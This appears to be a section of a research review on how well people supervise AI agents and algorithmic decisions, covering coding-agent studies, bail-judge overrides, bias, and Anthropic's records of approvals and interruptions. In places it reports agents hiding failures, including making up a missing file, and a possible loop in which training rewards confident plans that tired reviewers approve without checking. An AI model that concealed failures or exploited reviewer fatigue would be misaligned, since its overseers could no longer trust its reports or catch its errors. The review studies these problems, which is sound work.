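In an earlier round with 12 people, the researchers tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognized wrong answers 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, but only 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The questions differed between designs, so question difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Any display that mainly shows the process can mislead people in this way.

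### Feeling, acting and being vigilant

Even people with time to test an agent's work often miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In another two, it made a mistake that caused the supplied checks to fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two, it made a silent mistake that passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

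Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: perceived (how careful people think they have been), behavioural (what they do to check), and effective (whether they fix the defect).

Confidence was a poor guide to success. Participants missed the silent defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, on the task where they succeeded.

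In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than run the required checks, so skipped checking does not explain their failures either. Often, their extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

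Of the 43 failures, 34 occurred because the participant never produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In another five, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen, and in the last four, the participant recognised the defect but could not fix it. Automation bias in the strict sense fits the five misreadings best. A warning not to trust the agent too much might help with those, but in the 34 failures without such evidence, participants needed to know what to test.

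Automation bias was clearer in the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, where 12 people used a web agent for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it".

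In the programming study, people who fixed a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing. Counting clicks and keystrokes would therefore have been a misleading way for a company to check whether these reviewers were paying attention.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is only suggestive. If the effect does fade this quickly, reliable agents would be harder to supervise, because they produce long runs of correct work. The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent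 defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although they may simply have learned that the experiment included such defects.

### Watching an agent work

A human on the loop has less time to investigate, because the agent keeps working. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched OpenAI's web agent Operator do eight others. The pages used 16 kinds of trick, including ticking boxes in advance and making an optional account look compulsory.

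People avoided ten of the tricks more often with the agent than alone. For example, the share who avoided the trick of pre-ticked boxes rose from 33% to 80%. Four tricks fooled nobody in either condition, and two fooled people more often when they were watching the agent.

These figures compare supervised agents with people working alone, not with agents working alone, so they don't show how much the supervision helped. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator on its own avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People watching the agent did worst on those five. They avoided misleadingly worded questions 82% of the time, but the apparently compulsory account only 25% of the time, compared with 40% when they worked alone. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the agent, and people often gave in where it left the decision to them.

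People also noticed less when they supervised the agent. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative after 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess the agent's reasons, which left them less attention for the page.

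The participants watched recordings, and letting the video play counted as approval, much as saying nothing does with a real agent. But they couldn't take over the browser, and the money and personal details on the page weren't theirs.

### The irony of automation

People may tire after watching a machine for an hour, and after years of watching they may also get worse at the job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about loss of skill in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. A more advanced system may therefore depend more on the operator, even though it gives the operator less practice.

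Skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a process may no longer be skilled at controlling it. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. They also need to know what the process is currently doing, and learning this takes time they don't have if they must step in at once. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

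Drawing on studies of vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person monitoring a source where little happens can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, it is also unclear how a person can tell which of those decisions to reject. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely intervene.

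The programming study gives this argument some support. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Skill at the underlying work seems to help, and people who delegate that work get less practice at it. But the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and did not track how anyone's skill changed over time.

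Mitchell and colleagues apply the irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from other technology, including an observational study of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies, 1990s research on operators whom automation had left out of the loop, and work on boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. One newer study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but this does not establish a lasting loss of the ability to supervise.

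The evidence they cite on agents comes largely from developers' accounts and observations of how developers work. Experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and felt distant from the code they had to review. These shortcuts and the loss of familiarity are worrying, but they do not show that developers have become less able to find faults. Showing that would require testing the same people before and after a long period of supervising agents. For now, lasting skill loss among people who supervise agents is a reasonable prediction based on other fields.

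Supervisors need a break when they are tired but practice when their skill has faded. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues want supervisors to do the underlying task regularly without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that deciding whether to let an agent act is different from evaluating search results, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The improvement between rounds in the programming study suggests that people can learn to check better when someone shows them their mistakes, but most approval prompts don't provide that feedback.

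### Experts guarding their own systems

None of these experiments observed experts protecting systems they owned and understood. Such people might do much better than the paid testers. An administrator who knows a database has no backup can recognise a danger that a stranger would miss, and would suffer the consequences of missing it. Participants in the programming study said stakes affected their effort, and one said the tasks "felt low stakes".

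Other differences suggest that people would supervise agents less well in practice than in these experiments. Half the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's. Even Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command per session. A developer who supervises an agent on an ordinary project may see nothing dangerous for months, and usually has other work to do. According to Bainbridge, people are worst at this kind of monitoring.

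*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in real projects, covering 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. A higher approval rate does not show that they missed more defects. They may have learned, correctly, which agents' work needed less attention, and the flat median size of the submissions does not rule this out. They were also reviewing finished code before it was added to a project, which allows more time than deciding whether to approve a command that an agent is waiting to run.

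A better test would plant harmless fake dangers in experts' real work and count how many they stop. Airport security does this by inserting images of threats into baggage scans, and Mitchell and colleagues propose it for supervisors of agents. Anthropic's swapped prompt could be used almost unchanged if developers encountered it in their own projects. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. But supervisors may trust their agents too much, so some loss of trust could be acceptable.

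## Studies of whether human overrides bring bias back

The experiments on supervisors mostly counted the harmful actions that people let through, but people can also do harm by stepping in. Organisations often adopt algorithms because human decisions are erratic or prejudiced, and then let people overrule the algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) warn in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that this can "reintroduce the same human biases and mistakes" that led organisations to adopt the algorithm.

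### What the argument has to show

It isn't enough to show that the system is better than its overseers on average. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer overrides 50 of them. If the reviewer picks those 50 at random, about five will be among the system's errors, so the overrides fix five decisions and spoil 45. If 30 of the 50 are errors, the overrides fix 30 and spoil 20. In general, overriding n decisions changes the number of correct ones by

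n(2p − 1),

where p is the share of the overridden decisions that were wrong. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, overrides help if p is more than a half, however much better the system is overall. The argument therefore depends on whether people can tell which decisions to override.

Whether overrides bring bias back also depends on which of three effects "bias" refers to. One is unequal treatment of groups, such as harsher bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Another is systematic error of judgement. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk people charged with serious offences as dangerous. The third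 is inconsistency between reviewers, as when asylum judges who are randomly assigned cases grant asylum at very different rates.

Bias and inconsistency can occur separately. A judge who applies the same prejudice every day is biased but consistent, and unprejudiced judges can still disagree widely.

### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

The most informative test comes from bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. By law, judges there may consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on each risk and recommended release or detention. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54%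 of those it would have detained.

Comparing the judges with the algorithm is difficult for two reasons. First, a judge may override it only because she wants to release more people, which is a difference in policy rather than a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Second, a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how often defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if judges had released all of them.

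At the same release rate, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin to decide whom to override.

The study suggests this happened because some judges overreacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After hearing about another defendant who was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people. A chart in the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows these judges' release rate falling by about 12 percentage points. The stronger judges showed no such drop.

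The researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only what the algorithm could see, to test whether the judges' extra information helped. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever else they took into account was making their decisions worse. The stronger judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the stronger ones said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

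Letting only the good judges override would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show who was good. As groups, the better and weaker judges had similar politics and years of experience, and the one notable difference was that the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court would need a great many cases per judge, and a way to measure outcomes, before it could choose which judges may override based on merit.

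Hiring managers seem to have a similar problem. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who appeared to override the test's recommendations more often than others with similar applicant pools made worse hires on average. This evidence is less direct than the bail study's because it compares managers who override often with those who seldom do. Managers may also care about things that the firm's measure of a good hire leaves out.

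### Overrides and unequal treatment

Neither of these studies establishes that overrides widen gaps between groups. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that overrides often do, and that human discretion can "inject new forms of inconsistency and bias into decisions". Of the 41 policies Green examined from around the world, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concludes that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

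One of the clearest cases comes from Kentucky, which introduced bail recommendations based on defendants' risk scores. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommending lenient bail made it 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. But the recommendations also widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

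Part of that gap came from differences between judges. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), summarising an earlier version of the study, reports that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. This alone could produce a gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties have the same number of defendants recommended for lenient bail. In one, 80% of these defendants are white and judges follow the recommendation 90% of the time. In the other, 80% are Black and judges follow it 60% of the time. Across both counties, 84% of the white defendants get lenient bail, but only 66% of the Black defendants do. Training individual judges to be less prejudiced would not remove this gap, because it comes from inconsistency between judges. A wider gap also does not necessarily mean that Black defendants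 did worse than before the reform, because lenient bail could have become more common for both groups but increased more for white defendants.

Sentencing in Virginia shows how hard it can be to say whether an override is a mistake. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges there would depart from the algorithm's advice. Judges were often lenient with young offenders whom the algorithm rated as high risk. This is a systematic error if the only aim is to prevent reoffending. But the algorithm predicts only risk, and a judge may also think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences, and no similar argument can justify that difference.

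Laboratory experiments can hold the case constant. In experiments by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race. The participants were not judges, and their predictions had no consequences for anyone, so the results are better evidence of how people use advice than of how large the effect would be in court.

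In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether overseers correct an algorithm that discriminates. They asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to pay back. Participants earned more if the person they chose had done well. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and others from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

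The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. With the fair AI, choices became less biased by gender but not by nationality. Before the experiment, Germans and Italians had both tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality, and people overrode the fair AI's advice in line with such preferences. The experiment therefore supports the argument that overrides bring bias back, but removing the overseers would have helped only with the fair AI, because the generic one's preference for men would have remained.

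### When people with AI do worse than AI alone

Green's conclusion covers many kinds of decision, and a later meta-analysis helps show when it holds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

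The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than people, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface for different tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's advice. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with advice 90%.

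Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. If so, a system's superiority matters because overseers who perform worse than the system usually override the wrong decisions. Such overseers could still choose well, as the example of 50 overrides shows, but that was not the usual result in these experiments.

Neither explanations of the AI's reasoning nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference. But results varied greatly between experiments, and the comparison is demanding, since an organisation doesn't always know in advance whether its people or its system will do better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, but there are other ways to combine the two. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to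 the meta-analysis, points out that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements reliably does better than either alone. For people who work with AI directly, it recommends studying and supporting how they learn.

### Overseers who caught the machine's mistakes

The best evidence for letting people override an algorithm comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, an algorithm gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases were flagged "mandatory", and a worker who wanted to drop one needed a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the algorithm wrong information, often recording a zero where a family had a history with public services. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues study what workers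 did when the score was wrong.

The workers noticed some of the errors. They investigated 66% of the cases with the mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range, so the workers seem to have been responding to real need.

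Human reviewers were well placed to catch this fault because they could look up the correct records themselves and had learned the job before the algorithm existed. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the algorithm would have calculated from correct data. The study therefore shows that experienced workers can notice when a system has bad information, but not that they can outperform a system that is working properly. It's unclear whether workers trained after the algorithm arrived would do as well. Still, bad inputs are common in real systems, and full automation would have let every one of these errors through.

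The hotline is also a counterexample on race. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that overrides widened racial gaps. In a later study of the same hotline by Cheng and colleagues, workers reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) cite this and the Kentucky result as evidence that expert discretion can widen or narrow racial gaps. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, the reverse of what happened at the Allegheny County hotline.

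Many useful overrides probably differ from harmful ones because they draw on information the software lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in a trial at Georgia State University, where advisers met students regularly and had software that predicted who was at risk of failing. They tested whether advisers' choices about whom to help were related to students' later results in ways the software's data could not explain. They estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly guided by information the software did not have, and the advisers' notes mention factors such as money trouble and career plans. The test only rules out cases in which advisers' choices show no sign of extra knowledge, so it can't prove that they chose well.

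Experts may also protect people from arbitrary features of a system. Lee and colleagues built two models to score applicants to a selective American university. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show admissions officers. Showing them the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers seem to have treated the score as one piece of information among many. This is reassuring if the score depends partly on luck, but experts who give a score so little weight would also gain little from a very good one.

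The system is not always better than the people who override it, and in one court overriding a bail algorithm was usually the better choice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial there, the first randomised field trial of such an algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who received its recommendations followed them about 70% of the time, and their error rates were no different from those of judges who received none. A further analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than judges working without it, because it was needlessly harsh in imposing cash bail.

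### Bias that remains without the human

Preventing overseers from overriding an algorithm removes only the bias that their overrides add. Bias can also come from the records the algorithm learns from, which people and institutions produced, and from the aim that somebody chose for it.

Suppose 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, but the police record half of those offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 10% and 5%. An algorithm that predicts the records perfectly will rate people from the more heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as likely to reoffend. A judge who knows this and discounts the score would be correcting a bias, but a study that uses rearrest to measure reoffending would count the judge's decision as an error.

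Uneven policing could undermine the bail study. To check, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis using only missed court dates, and the results were similar. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider missed court dates a more reliable measure because they depend less on where the police spend their time. Uneven policing is therefore unlikely to explain why most of those judges did worse than the algorithm, though it remains a serious problem for algorithms that predict arrests.

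Deleting sensitive information from the data doesn't necessarily make an algorithm fairer. Age, for instance, is correlated with race in American criminal records, so an algorithm can treat racial groups differently even without data on race. Ignoring gender can also be unfair to women, because it tends to make a model overestimate their risk of reoffending. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, leaving out gender and nationality lowered the AI's measured accuracy in the lending task from about 92% to 85%, so someone has to decide whether leaving them out is worth the loss of accuracy.

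There is also no neutral definition of fairness. When two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an algorithm generally cannot ensure both that a "high risk" label is right equally often for each group and that each group has the same rates of false alarms and misses. Choosing between these is a decision about values. If no person reviews each case, whoever designed or bought the system still makes that choice, and it applies to every case.

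### From one score to many steps

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who receive a single score or recommendation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, notes that oversight research has only recently turned to agents. People overseeing an agent have to check its steps as well as its result, which makes it harder to know which decisions to override. The bail judges already found this difficult with a single report on each defendant.

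Systematic error and inconsistency probably also affect people who oversee agents. A developer who has just read about an agent wiping someone's disk may start refusing harmless deletions, much as the weaker judges became stricter after an unrelated violent crime. Unequal treatment of groups matters only when the agent's actions affect people differently, such as when it screens job applicants or decides who gets a refund.

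Overriding an agent also differs from overriding a risk score in what counts as a mistake. The law sets a bail judge's aim, but a laptop's owner decides what the agent is for, so if the owner wants to keep an old folder, deleting it is a mistake. Owners also have private information more often than judges do, because they know which photos matter and often haven't told the agent.

One kind of mistake is also usually worse than the other. If both were equally bad, an override would have to be right more than half the time to be worthwhile. But if letting a dangerous action through is 50 times worse than stopping a harmless one, as in Turan's model, stopping an action is worthwhile whenever it has more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. Many overrides that look bad by the bail study's standard would be sensible by this one.

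But small errors add up over a long task. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. If they made such mistakes independently, a task with 20 necessary actions would have about a 30% chance of avoiding a wrongful refusal. An agent can often find another way to do the task after a refusal, so a wrongful refusal doesn't always make the task fail. The new way may be worse, though. To detect that, researchers would need to compare finished tasks with and without the reviewer, rather than score each override separately.

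Human overrides may be easier to evaluate with AI agents than in the courts. A court cannot find out what a detained defendant would have done if released, but a company can often run an agent's blocked command on a copy of its files and see what happens. This would let researchers measure directly which overrides were right, at least for actions that don't involve other people.

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives another reason to be cautious about applying these results to agents. Its losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. In creative tasks, such as writing text or making an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, although the results were few and the gain was not statistically significant. Approving a command is a choice between fixed options, while writing a program with an agent is creative work, so people may add more by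 shaping what an agent does than by accepting or refusing each step.

### Approvals as training data

Overrides and approvals could also affect future agents, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how often users are satisfied or complain. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because the explanation reads well. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training rewards explanations that are confident and easy to skim. The next agent's plans are then easier to approve without thinking, so its reviewers check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it if developers keep rewarding approval when reviewers haven't checked the plans carefully.

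Nobody appears to have observed the whole loop, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". There is good evidence that reviewers sometimes approve actions carelessly. Training labels based on the answers of Anthropic's testers, for example, would have marked most of the dangerous commands as acceptable. There is also evidence that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them, and that some agents hide their failures, such as by making up a file they couldn't find. But none of this shows that approvals from tired reviewers made an agent harder to supervise.

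People's past decisions already become training data in other fields. The admissions models that Lee and colleagues tested learned from earlier admissions decisions, so any prejudice in those decisions could have shaped the scores that later officers saw. This feedback loop may be weak, since the officers hardly reacted to which score they were shown. With agents, the strength of the loop depends largely on how developers use human approvals. Developers increasingly use feedback from AI models instead of people, which could weaken the loop but would also give human reviewers less chance to correct what the agent learns.

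Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of review quality before training on them. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's explanations become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. A more direct test would be to train two copies of an agent, one on all approvals and the other only on approvals from reviewers who had caught planted errors. If the loop is real, people should miss more of the first copy's mistakes.

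## Records of how deployed agents are supervised

As people gain experience with coding agents, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt their agents more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports both trends from millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents other companies built on Anthropic's models. The people in these records were doing their own work, so they had more at stake than paid testers. But the records show what people did and seldom whether they were right, because nobody planted known dangers for them to find.

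### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic measured Claude Code's work in turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn has stayed at about 45 seconds, with little change, but the longest turns have grown. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had passed 45 minutes, though it then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were only part of the reason. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it larger tasks.

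People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, while users with around ten sessions did so in 5%.

Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because people who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Once they turn the approval prompts off, interrupting is the main way left to stop it. Moving from in the loop to on the loop should therefore increase interruptions even if people pay no more attention than before.

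This probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose that all sessions have the same number of turns, and that the chance of an interruption depends only on whether the prompts are on. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns with prompts on and 21% with prompts off. That gap seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may be better at judging when to step in, and may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

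Interruptions are weak evidence of safety, because people who interrupt to correct a design may still miss a command that erases their files. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

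Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. About a third of these stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% asked for approval or confirmation. Such questions help only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. Davidov's agent asked about the temporary files but not about the renaming.

Anthropic knows less about the agents that its customers build, because it can analyse only individual tool calls (each a single use of a piece of software by an agent). A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these calls. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones, which are harder to follow. Only 0.8% of the calls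 seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of almost a million.

Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tended to be simple and to work under human supervision. Both sources describe a period that ended in early 2026. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can test the results.

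### Prompts, plans and blanket permissions

By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 1% were for harmful actions. The rate looks more concerning alongside the experiment in which testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

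The figure for plans shows that people push back when they have something to judge. But most rejected plans aren't dangerous. Developers have opinions about how to organise a program, and rejecting a plan may be how they ask for a revision. To judge a shell command, they may have to find out what it does to files they aren't looking at. The difference between plans and commands is a reason to involve people in planning, but it doesn't show that they would catch more dangers there.

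Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because an agent that can run Python can run any program it writes, including one that deletes a folder. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

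People who set standing rules in Yan's short experiment mostly chose "ask", but people who face prompts for months seem to choose differently. The company Gusto told Anthropic that prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore end up with less human review than one that requires it for a few things.

### Harm in flagged sessions

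Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval with harm under auto mode, in which software reviews the actions. It started with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm (at the level of deleting rows from a live database) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

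These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag as well as on how much harm occurs. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flag all 63. If they also flag 937 harmless sessions under manual approval and 2,562 in auto mode, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. This could happen if long unattended sessions tend to look suspicious. Flagging could also skew the shares the other way, in which case auto mode's advantage would be larger than they suggest. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so nobody else can calculate the rate of harm per session.

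The users had also chosen their mode, because auto mode wasn't yet the default. A developer repairing a live database might have kept manual approval on because the work was risky. And since so many users have standing permissions, some of the harm in "manual" sessions may have come from commands that nobody saw. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about careful human review. It better reflects the mix of prompts and permissions that people actually work with, which is also what a company would be replacing if it switched to auto mode.

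### How developers and scientists check the work

Usage records can't show why people check some things and skip others. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews conducted in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and instead spent their effort preparing the task and reviewing the finished code. The researchers suspect this was because the developers split their work into small pieces, so each run was short and looking at the result seemed enough.

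This is compatible with the rising interruption rate, because people can interrupt an agent without watching it closely. Some of the developers treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble, which fits the 17% of interruptions that Anthropic attributes to slow, stuck or excessive work. Correcting an agent was harder than interrupting it. One developer found that an agent tended to stay off track even after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

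Reviewing finished code was slow too. When a developer asked for a fix, the agent might also change other code, so in principle the developer had to reread everything. Many took shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan or the test results. One developer argued that with good enough tests a team could treat the code as a "complete black box". Others skimmed the agent's summaries.

The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues showed that code can pass its tests and still be wrong. A fourth shortcut seems even more worrying. Developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a language or library, so they checked least where they were least able to spot a mistake. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and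 felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and some of the developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The interviews can't show how common each habit is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all of them gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews also took place before the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled.

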